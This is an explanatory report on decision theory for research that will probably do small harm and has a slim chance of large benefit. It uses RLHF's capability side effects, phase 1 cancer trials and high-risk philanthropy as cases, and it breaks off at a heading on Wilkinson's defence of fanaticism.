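# Weighing likely small harms against unlikely large benefits in research

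## What kind of research decision is this?

Some research will probably do a little harm and has a small chance of doing a great deal of good. Doctors face this prospect when they give a new cancer drug to its first patients. Philanthropists face it when they back an idea that will most likely fail, and AI researchers face it when a technique meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more powerful. They all have to decide before they know the outcome, because the project itself produces the evidence. Decision theorists, ethics boards and grant-makers each have methods for such cases, which sometimes lead to different answers.

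Four quantities describe the decision: the probability p that the project does harm, the size h of that harm, the probability q of the hoped-for benefit, and the size B of that benefit. In the cases this report considers, p is high, h is small, q is low and B is large. "Small" here means small compared with B, so the harm may still be considerable.

The probabilities of harm and benefit need not add up to one, since a project can do both or neither. Suppose the probability of harm, p, is 0.9, the probability of benefit, q, is 0.05, and the two occur independently. The project then does only harm in 85.5% of cases, neither in 9.5%, both in 4.5%, and only good in 0.5%. Anyone who judges the decision by its result will usually think it was a mistake, even if it was sound.

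### Three cases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards outputs that people rate highly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that researchers first developed it as a safety technique and that it also makes AI systems more helpful to their users. The fear is that more useful systems attract more money, so dangerous systems arrive sooner and society has less time to prepare. Everyone exposed to advanced AI would bear that harm, and everyone would benefit if the technique, or something built on it, prevented a catastrophe. The developer and its customers benefit straight away, but hardly any of the people exposed agreed to the trade-off.

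A phase 1 cancer trial tests which dose of a new drug is safe. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, explain that participants have usually had advanced cancer and no standard treatment left. They bear the side effects, the extra biopsies and the days in hospital. Future patients gain most if the drug succeeds, but success is unlikely. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval* reports that 13 of 120 drugs won a first US approval within eight years. Participants do consent, but most hope for a direct medical benefit, and some mistake the trial for care tailored to them. *Risk and benefit for targeted therapy agents in paediatric phase I trials* points out that children under 16 cannot consent, so an adult does it for them.

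The third case is a grant for a speculative idea. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains why this philanthropic funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes grants with a high risk of failure. One of its historical models is Katharine McCormick, who paid for contraceptive research that the medical establishment largely shunned and that led to the birth control pill. When such a grant fails, the usual loss is the good the money would otherwise have done. That loss falls on the people a safer grant would have helped, who did not agree to the gamble and will probably never hear of it. Some grants also do damage, as when a badly run campaign sets back the policy it promotes.

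### Expected value and counterfactual effect

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving gives the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and the funder regards them as equally promising. In the notation above, a project's expected harm is ph and its expected benefit is qB, and these are the two quantities to compare.

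Harm and benefit must both be counterfactual, meaning that they are measured against what would have happened without the project, so much depends on what the alternative is. If the million dollars would otherwise stay in the bank, the risky grant does no harm. If the money would otherwise go to the safe grant, the risky one has a 90% chance of saving 500 fewer lives and a 10% chance of saving 4,500 more. In that case the harm is likely and the benefit is unlikely but larger, and the expected harm equals the expected benefit.

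In the AI case, the counterfactual question is whether somebody else would have done the work. If another laboratory would have developed RLHF six months later, the original researchers brought its effects forward by six months and do not deserve all the blame or credit for them.

### General capabilities and their side effects

General capabilities are an AI system's broad abilities, such as reasoning, planning and prediction, as opposed to its safety properties. A capability externality is an increase in those abilities that is a side effect of safety research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) compare a method that improves a model's score on some measure of safety without making it more intelligent with one that raises both. In the second case, the gain in intelligence is an externality. One of their examples is training on user preferences, because users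 tend to prefer smarter models. Another is truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is a gain in capability, or by becoming more honest and better at judging its own uncertainty, which is closer to a pure safety gain.

An early large test of RLHF shows how hard the sorting can be. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward for training OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The tuned models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one standard test, and about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful. The training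 also lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, though the team largely removed this loss by adjusting the method. Whether this counts as a capability externality depends on whether one measures the models' usefulness, which rose a lot, or their ability on benchmark tasks, which fell slightly in some cases.

More recent developments strengthen this worry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a growing part of AI progress comes from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. RLHF is one of these techniques, so safety researchers who work on this stage may be close to a main source of capability gains.

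Even so, people disagree about whether a capability gain, which is h in the AI case, is a harm at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves regard its effect on safety as mixed, because a more intelligent system may avoid more accidents but may also do more damage in the wrong hands. There is hardly any such disagreement about the side effects of a cancer drug.

### The opposite shape: a modest benefit and a rare disaster

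Other research will probably bring a modest benefit but has a small chance of causing a disaster, which is called a tail risk. Experiments that make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible are the familiar example.

One rule safety engineers use for tail risks is to count reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. A success probability s gives −log₁₀(1 − s) nines, so each additional nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that some number of nines is enough for most risks, but not for existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because nobody can recover from even one failure.

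A rule that requires near-certainty of avoiding harm doesn't suit research whose harm is likely but small. If an ethics board required 99% reliability against any harm at all, no phase 1 trial could start, because some burden on the participants is close to certain. A board that asked only whether the worst case was tolerable would be too lenient, because it would approve any project with a small enough harm, however poor the prospect of a benefit.

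Funders' habits are just as poorly suited to research that could cause a disaster. Open Philanthropy compared high-risk giving to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The comparison holds as long as a failure loses little more than the money invested. After a disaster, there may be no later success to make up for it. Repetition also raises the risk. A 1% chance of disaster, taken 100 times independently, gives a 63% chance of at least one. A clean record is weak reassurance too, because an activity with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per run will get through 100 runs without one about 90% of the time.

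Few real projects involve only likely small harms and unlikely large benefits. Phase 1 trials carry a small risk of death as well as likely lesser harms; *Outcomes Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Patients With Advanced Cancers* reports treatment-related deaths in 0.9% of 738 patients. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, may also carry a small risk of severe harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques giving people fine control over an AI system can also help those who would use it to cause a catastrophe, though the paper does not treat this as sufficient reason to give up on alignment.

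The speed-up from AI safety research is harder to classify. One can describe it as the near-certain loss of a few days' preparation or as a tiny increase in the probability of a catastrophe, and both may be true of the same project. Someone who goes by expected value alone should reach the same answer with either description, but someone who gives extra weight to disasters may not, and so has to decide which description the argument is about.

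### Funding a project, and carrying it out

Deciding whether to fund a project is separate from deciding how to conduct and publish it. Delaney and colleagues advise that funders should often back "moonshots" that will probably fail but would matter greatly if they worked, and that they should be more reluctant to fund research that does harm as well as good. Both pieces of advice apply to projects with likely small harms and unlikely large benefits.

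After a project is funded, the researchers can still change all four quantities. In the traditional cancer trial, three patients take the lowest dose, doctors watch them for serious toxicity, and another three then take a higher dose. Starting low protects the early patients from toxic doses. But if the tolerable dose turns out to be much higher, more of them receive too little of the drug to benefit, as Heynemann and colleagues observe.

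Deciding whether to publish involves a similar trade-off. Delaney and colleagues say AI companies have reasons to keep some safety research private, because competitors could use it to build more capable systems and attackers could learn how to defeat the safeguards. They consider publishing work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, fairly unproblematic, but think it safer to withhold some work on resisting attacks. However, a method that stays inside one company protects only that company's models, and outsiders cannot check it.

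Disclosure is a milder step. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure how a method affects general capabilities as well as safety, and *Misalignment or misuse?* asks for every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of possible misuse. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, gives a frank example. Its authors hope to improve RLHF and so help alignment research, but they concede that better models of human preferences could also hasten existential risk. Such a statement helps readers and funders judge the work, but does not by itself reduce the harm.

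The order of the decisions also matters, because by the time of publication the researchers know far more about whether the method works than the funder did when it approved the project. A funder can therefore back a project whose results it may later want to restrict, provided it agrees on any restrictions with the researchers in advance. If the publication plan is careless, the funder has reason to ask for a better one before it considers refusing the money.

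### How the comparison goes wrong

All four quantities are guesses, and q is often the least reliable. A few dozen past grants cannot show whether the chance of success is 1% or 0.1%, yet the expected benefit is ten times larger at 1%. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates are too optimistic and accepts this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. Such errors take a long time to correct through experience. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Coefficient Giving, notes that it is harder to learn from an approach in which failures are common. If most grants are expected to fail, one more failure provides little information.

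Estimates of harm can be just as imprecise. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two people estimated how far the release of ChatGPT had brought forward the arrival of advanced AI. One put it at 1 to 4 weeks and the other at 8 to 16. They roughly agreed that the release had added about $10 billion to that year's investment in AI, but disagreed over how directly the money would go towards the most advanced systems and how much a race between Google and Microsoft would add. There was also disagreement over how much of the effect was due to RLHF and how much would have happened without it.

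*Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis covering dozens of models, found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities. A researcher who reports a better score on such a benchmark may be counting a gain in general capabilities, which is the externality, as the safety benefit. Waiting for better measurements also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive data.

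People who agree on every number can still disagree about the decision, because they differ in their attitudes to risk. Coefficient Giving is indifferent in principle between saving 500 lives for certain and a one-in-ten chance of saving 5,000. Many thoughtful people would choose the certain 500. They are risk-averse, meaning that they give bad outcomes more weight than the probabilities alone would. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake. They also disagree about extreme cases, where expected value can favour a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough benefit over a certain good.

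Finally, harms add up across projects. If each of 200 safety projects brings dangerous AI forward by half a day, together they bring it forward by 100 days, but a reviewer of any one project sees only half a day at stake. The benefits may not add up in the same way, because a second solution to a problem is worth much less than the first. Safety research does cluster in some areas. Of the 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues collected for January 2022 to July 2024, 31 were about enhancing human feedback, the family of methods that includes RLHF.

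*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models the leakage from safety into capabilities as a property of a fund's whole portfolio. A number between 0 and 1 expresses how strongly the funded work correlates with general capabilities, where 0 means the work leaves them untouched. The model yields a critical value for this number, which is lower when more safety work remains to be done and higher when projects deliver more safety per unit of leakage. The fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation is under a ceiling set some way below the critical value. The proposal is theoretical, and it depends on somebody being able to measure each project's correlation reliably before funding it.

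## When do the expected benefits exceed the expected harms?

A project's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm when qB > ph, where q is the chance of success, B is the size of the benefit, p is the chance of harm, and h is the size of the harm. Dividing both sides by B shows that the project has a positive expected value when q is greater than ph/B, the break-even probability.

A project with a 90% chance of doing a harm of size 1 and a 1% chance of bringing a benefit of size 200 has an expected harm of 0.9 and an expected benefit of 2, for an expected value of +1.1. To break even, the chance of the benefit would need to be only 0.45% (0.9/200), less than half of the actual 1%. But if the harm and the benefit occur independently, there is an 89% chance (0.9 × 0.99) that the project will do harm and bring no benefit, and someone averse to risk might turn it down for that reason alone.

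The test requires harms and benefits to be measured in the same unit. In a cancer trial, someone has to decide how many days of nausea for a participant weigh as much as an extra year of life for a future patient. If a different exchange rate made the benefit worth 80 instead of 200, the break-even probability would rise to about 1.1% and the project would fail the test.

A small error in the estimated chance of success could also make the expected value negative. If the true chance were 0.4% instead of 1%, the expected value would be −0.1, and a short track record would not reveal the mistake.

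### What would have happened anyway

Both the benefits and the harms have to be measured against what would happen without the research. This makes the task easier in one respect because, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), one can estimate the difference between two choices without estimating the total value of either.

Let a be the chance that others would soon cause the same harm anyway, and b the chance that others would soon deliver the same benefit. The test becomes (1 − b)qB > (1 − a)ph. The project above then fares as follows:

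| Chance others cause the harm anyway | Chance others deliver the benefit anyway | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Expected value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 2.00 | +1.10 | 0.45% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.18 | 2.00 | +1.82 | 0.09% |
| 0% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 1.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.18 | 0.40 | +0.22 | 0.45% |

Researchers in a crowded field can easily make the mistake of discounting a project's harms because a rival would cause them anyway, while forgetting that the same rival would probably deliver the benefits too. If the harms and benefits shrink in the same proportion, whichever was larger is still larger, but the decision to go ahead matters much less.

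Other research can reduce a trial's expected benefit without reducing its expected harm. Suppose two companies are each about to test a similar drug. The second company's trial will burden its own patients whether or not the first trial goes ahead, so the first company can't discount the harm to its participants. But if the drug works, future patients would have had the second company's version anyway, so the first company can count only the benefit its own version adds.

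The expected benefit also depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. If a discovery would bring a steady benefit for 20 years before something better replaced it, and another team would make the same discovery two years later, the project adds only two years of benefit, or a tenth of B. Its expected benefit falls from 2 to 0.2, well below the expected harm of 0.9.

### Why rare benefits need a larger discount

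So far we have treated q and B as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them, and estimates for rare events are much rougher, in proportion to their size, than estimates for common ones. A funder might have records of 100 comparable projects, of which 90 did some harm and one succeeded. The standard error, which is how far such a frequency typically strays from the true probability, is 3 percentage points for harm, or about 3% of the estimate. For success it is about 1 percentage point, which is as large as the estimate itself. The funder would need records of about 89,000 projects to make its estimate for success as precise, in proportion to its size, as its estimate for harm.

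The size of a likely small harm is usually easier to estimate than the size of an unlikely large benefit. People have measured side effects, hospital days and wasted grants many times, but nobody has yet seen the breakthrough a project is aiming for. People do disagree about the size of some likely harms, such as the speed-up in AI development from AI safety research.

Funders choose the projects that look best, and those tend to be the ones whose estimates are too favourable. If funders chose projects at random, rough estimates would do less damage because the errors would tend to balance out. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

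In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration of the optimizer's curse, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. It is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributed those figures to a simulation error. The expected disappointment also grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations with 30 equally good ones.

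A research funder can end up backing only proposals that aren't worth doing, even when its reviewers' ratings are right on average. Suppose 100 proposals each have a true expected benefit of 0.2 and an expected harm of 0.9, so none is worth doing. Reviewers rate the expected benefit at 2 for five of them and at about 0.105 for the other 95. The average rating is 0.2, so the reviewers are neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. But the funder, applying qB > ph to each rating, backs only the five overrated proposals. It expects a net benefit of 1.1 from each, when the true expected value is −0.7. Underrating the other 95 doesn't offset this loss, because the funder rejects them.

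Avoiding spreadsheets does not prevent the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares opportunities informally, but whose judgements are still uncertain and may be biased, and who still picks the opportunity that looks most attractive.

### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before seeing the estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a 2007 article that overlapped with theirs and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this kind of analysis, the whole batch of options helps to set the prior. A funder with the 100 proposals above would notice that the average rating was 0.2 and suspect that the five rated at 2 owed much of their lead to error.

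Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He argued against donors who accept that an estimate is very rough but use it unadjusted because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66 out of 5. Under that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

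A research proposal has no pile of reviews to count, so Karnofsky weights the estimate by its reliability instead. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), then:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

The weight w equals the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if the error's standard deviation is twice the prior's, the estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

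Suppose projects of this kind have an average expected benefit of 0.2, and a reviewer estimates 2 for a particular project. If the reviewer's estimate gets weight w and the average gets the rest, the adjusted benefit is 0.2 + 1.8w. This exceeds the expected harm of 0.9 only if w is more than about 39%.

| Typical error, as a multiple of the prior's spread | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted expected benefit | Expected value |
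|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.64 | +0.74 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.10 | +0.20 |
| 1.25 | 39% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.56 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.38 | −0.52 |

The same correction barely changes the estimate of harm. If similar projects do an expected harm of 0.5 on average and the estimate of 0.9 gets a weight of 95%, the adjusted figure is 0.88. Estimates of rare benefits should be discounted more because they are less reliable and usually further from what is typical. A cautious reviewer who halved the estimated benefit would get 1.0 and approve the project. Karnofsky objects to such rules of thumb because the right discount depends on how weak the estimate is, how firm the prior is and how far apart they are.

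He also concludes that extravagant claims can count for less the more they promise. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims a value of X with a typical error as large as X itself. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Multiplying the claim by a fixed small probability that it is right would never have this effect, because a big enough claim could always make up for the small probability.

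Toby Ord, a philosopher then working with the charity group Giving What We Can, replied in the comments. He agreed that estimates need adjusting but thought Karnofsky had conflated whether to maximise expected value, which Ord thought fairly uncontroversial in such cases, with how to calculate it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post, read Karnofsky as making a third point, that expected value may be the right goal but explicit calculations are so hard to get right that heuristics and intuition often serve that goal better.

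Ord's technical objection bears more directly on research. He accepted a normal distribution for many cases but not for the extravagant claims. A normal prior treats extreme values as almost impossible, so if a few projects in a field really are a thousand times better than the typical one, it will discount the real breakthroughs along with the imaginary ones. The X/(X² + 1) result depends on the normal prior, and also on the error growing in proportion to the claim.

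Choosing the prior is hard. One commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that a certain type of health charity could save a life for about $100, and assumed that this was in the top 5% for its kind. If the middle 95% of such charities spanned four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the typical one would spend about $4,500 to save a life. If they spanned only one, it would spend about $260. Nobody in the discussion had data to show which spread was right.

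Organisations that run many experiments are better placed to choose the prior and the weight. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of the correction reduced bias in evaluations at Meta more than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A funder of speculative science has no such stream of results, so it will have to choose both by judgement, but it can at least ask whether it trusts a 1% estimate enough to give it 39% of the weight.

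### When the sign of the total effect is unclear

Discounting applies to effects that somebody has tried to estimate. Every project also has effects that nobody included in h or B, and over the long run these may outweigh both. If U is their expected value, the project is worth 1.1 + U.

Greaves separates two versions of this problem. In one, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom, and eventually which children are born and everything they do. These effects don't fade with time or neatly cancel out. If each one is like an independent coin toss that adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. Nobody can know whether helping her will in fact turn out for the best.

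Greaves argues that this "simple" cluelessness is not a problem for anyone who goes by expected value. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The two deserve equal probability, so they cancel in expectation and U is zero. The philosopher James Lenman rejects this step because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities where the evidence favours neither side. The principle leads to contradictions if applied without limits. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could give "red" a probability of one half by treating the options as "red" and "not red", or a much lower one by treating red as one of many colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be sound, even if nobody has yet worked out the exact restriction, because the statistics of medical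 trials depend on something like it.

Greaves's "complex" cases are harder. In these, there are real reasons to think that each option has much better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Her example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives saved, but saving them also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't use indifference to cancel them out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If so, the problem is wider than Greaves believes.

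Suppose reasonable views about a research project put U anywhere from −5 to +5. The project's expected value then ranges from −3.9 to +6.1, while refusing it has an expected value of zero. Greaves accepts that the rational response may be to settle on some probabilities and act on them, but she also explores keeping the whole set of reasonable probabilities. A liberal rule then permits any option unless another is better on every reasonable view, so the funder may back the project or refuse it. A restrictive rule forbids any option that is worse than another on even one reasonable view, which rules out both. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

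In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that because many consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people imagine others only vaguely, there is nothing precise to assign a probability and a value to. His summary of the argument, also called *Cluelessness* (2026), has three premises. First, preferring one action for the good of everyone, impartially considered, requires reason to think that an ideally informed version of oneself would give it the higher expected value. Second, no such reason exists if one's grasp of the consequences is coarse enough. Third, everyone's grasp of the total consequences of any action is that coarse. Together, these premises imply that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

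Some philosophers argue that unknown effects should cancel out, as in the simple cases. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consequence ought to change one's view of those still undiscovered, so one can no longer assume that they cancel out. Others object that everyday decisions also have unforeseen consequences, yet people are plainly not clueless when making them. DiGiovanni responds that people understand the mechanisms in everyday matters and have a record of success, whereas those who try to improve the distant future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions.

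*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out the implications of what one already knows. On that model, we can estimate the limits of unawareness, so at some point it makes sense to stop deliberating and act. This is more hopeful, but it covers only consequences that follow from facts a person already has. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) tests the third premise by starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe and gradually adding real-life complications, to find where a justified comparison becomes arbitrary.

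Elliott Thornley won an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum by arguing that some actions can be ruled out even without precise probabilities (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). In the example above, suppose a half-hearted version of the project would be worth +1 on the most hopeful view and −2.5 on the gloomiest. Neither full funding nor refusal is better on both views, but tossing a coin to choose between them is, at +3.05 and −1.95. This rules out the half-hearted version but leaves open whether to fund the project fully or refuse it.

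Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed preferences that come in degrees. One of his measures divides the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing the project with refusal gives 1.1/5, or 0.22, a mild preference for going ahead. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that anyone could set the limits of the range firmly enough. The example supports his doubt, because if the lowest reasonable value of U were −8 instead of −5, the midpoint would fall to −0.4 and the preference would reverse.

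Another essay defended "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, liked the essay's reasoning but doubted that the best versions of bracketing would give practical guidance, since even a donation to fight malaria helps some people in the far future and hurts others. The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

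DiGiovanni's argument, even if sound, gives no more reason to refuse a project than to go ahead with it, because refusing also has unknown long-run effects. He also says that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide choices. An ethics board that weighs a trial's burdens on participants against its likely use to later patients can continue much as before. The argument weakens the case for research far more when the supposed benefit lies in the distant future, as with research meant to reduce existential risk.

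### What a pilot is worth

Most projects can be done in stages. Suppose a pilot does a tenth of the expected harm, 0.09, and screens out half of the projects that would fail and none that would succeed. The full project then goes ahead in 50.5% of cases, made up of the 1% that would succeed and half of the 99% that would fail. Its expected harm drops from 0.9 to about 0.45, while the expected benefit stays at 2. Subtracting both the pilot's harm and the full project's harm from the benefit gives an expected value of about 1.5, compared with 1.1 without a pilot.

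The benefit is unchanged, so the whole gain comes from avoiding harm in projects that would have failed. A pilot that never rejects a good project is therefore worth running if the share of all projects it stops is larger than the pilot's share of the harm. Here, it would have to stop a little over 10% of the failures.

Wrongly rejecting a good project lowers the expected value far more. If the pilot led the funder to reject more than about 18% of the projects that would have succeeded, the funder would do better to skip it. A pilot no better than a coin toss would cut the expected value to 0.46. A pilot would also lose its advantage if it delayed the full project long enough to forgo 18% of the benefit. So when a project is unlikely to succeed, the funder should use a pilot to stop only clear failures and let doubtful cases continue.

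Pilots help most when the estimate is unreliable. With a weight of 20%, the adjusted benefit was 0.56 and the project's expected value was −0.34, which is a reason to refuse it. Running the same pilot first raises the expected value to about +0.02. An adjusted benefit of 0.56 implies a 0.28% chance of success, which is below the break-even probability, but among projects that pass the pilot the chance is about 0.56%, which is above it. The funder can therefore justify the pilot, although it could not justify the full project without one.

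Karnofsky complained that taking raw estimates at face value gives people no reason to investigate them, especially when one option looks far better than the rest, which is when scepticism is most useful. Treating a pilot study and the later decision about whether to continue as one plan gives people a reason to investigate, because the chance to stop is itself valuable.

All this assumes that a pilot does less harm than the full study. That is broadly true of drug trials, where fewer patients means fewer people with side effects. But when the harm comes from an idea becoming known, a small published experiment can reveal as much as a large one, so a pilot is useful only if it stays confidential. A pilot also tests only whether a method works, so a funder who doubts that success would be good for the world will still have that doubt afterwards.

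## Is it rational to accept a likely harm for a small chance of a large benefit?

A funder may be confident that a project's chance of success exceeds the break-even probability and still hesitate to accept a 90% chance of doing harm for a 1% chance of doing good. Whether the hesitation is a mistake depends on why anyone should maximise expected value. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses two arguments for doing so.

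One argument for maximising expected value is that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value in the long run. Kosonen objects that this supports only the policy that is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better, which is not always maximising expected value. In her example, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Heads would create a fantastic number of happy planets, and tails would bring everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. The coin is so biased that the chance of getting even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. If the prize is large enough, accepting every offer maximises expected value, but refusing every offer is almost certain to turn out better.

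The other argument starts from the result that anyone whose preferences satisfy four standard conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The two conditions that matter here are transitivity and independence. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both. Defenders of these conditions point to "money pumps", series of trades that leave the trader with a sure loss. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money.

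Utility in this argument represents preferences between gambles, so saving 2,000 people need not have twice the utility of saving 1,000. Kosonen points out that the standard conditions imply an upper limit on utility. So the best-known formal argument for expected utility does not support giving each additional life the same weight no matter how many are saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory, but lists unbounded value and risk aversion among its major challenges.

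### Smaller chances, larger prizes

Expected value favours a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving one person for certain. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, points out that the chance can keep shrinking as long as the number of people grows to match. In an extreme case known as Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The stranger can always raise the promise if it is not yet large enough for expected value to favour paying.

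Karnofsky's correction for unreliable estimates deals with many such offers, because a promised benefit can lose credibility faster than it grows. The choice is harder when the probabilities are reliable. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for cutting the probability of receiving them by a tenth of a percent.

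| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a guaranteed year for almost no chance of winning anything. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. A timid person refuses one of the trades, which means that for some tiny drop in probability, no increase in the prize is large enough to compensate. A reckless person accepts them all. The third response is to hold that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity.

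The proof starts with any certain good. Unless timidity is true, some larger prize at a slightly lower probability is better, and some even larger prize at a slightly lower probability again is better than that. A finite number of these steps can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain good, so recklessness is true.

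Refusing to give up a little probability of success for a much larger benefit is harder to defend than it sounds. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 people. In a second raffle with the same chance of winning, a win saves 10,000, except that in 1% of wins the mechanism fails and only 999 are saved. The second raffle is plainly better. A third, which saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails, is better again. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if the mechanism fails. Anyone who says this final raffle is no better than the first must either reject one of the small, obvious improvements along the way or give up transitivity.

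The most natural reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point more happy years or more lives add almost nothing. But then the importance of what we do here depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be a trivial improvement. An upper limit also implies extreme caution at ordinary odds. Someone near the limit would refuse a fair coin toss that turned 10¹⁰ happy years into 10⁸⁰ on heads but added one second of misery on tails.

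Recklessness has problems of its own. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth and so on, so its expected value is infinite and it is better than every prize it can pay. Whoever wins would trade the winnings for a fresh ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove, without relying on expected value theory, that every reckless view allows gambles that are better than all their possible prizes, given one very weak principle about which gambles are better. A reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs. The descendants are almost sure that such payoffs are impossible, but they keep spending because they can never become completely sure.

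Beckstead and Thomas don't think any of the three responses is acceptable as it stands. They are not inclined to give up transitivity themselves, but they think the other two responses could reasonably make someone more confident in that option.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

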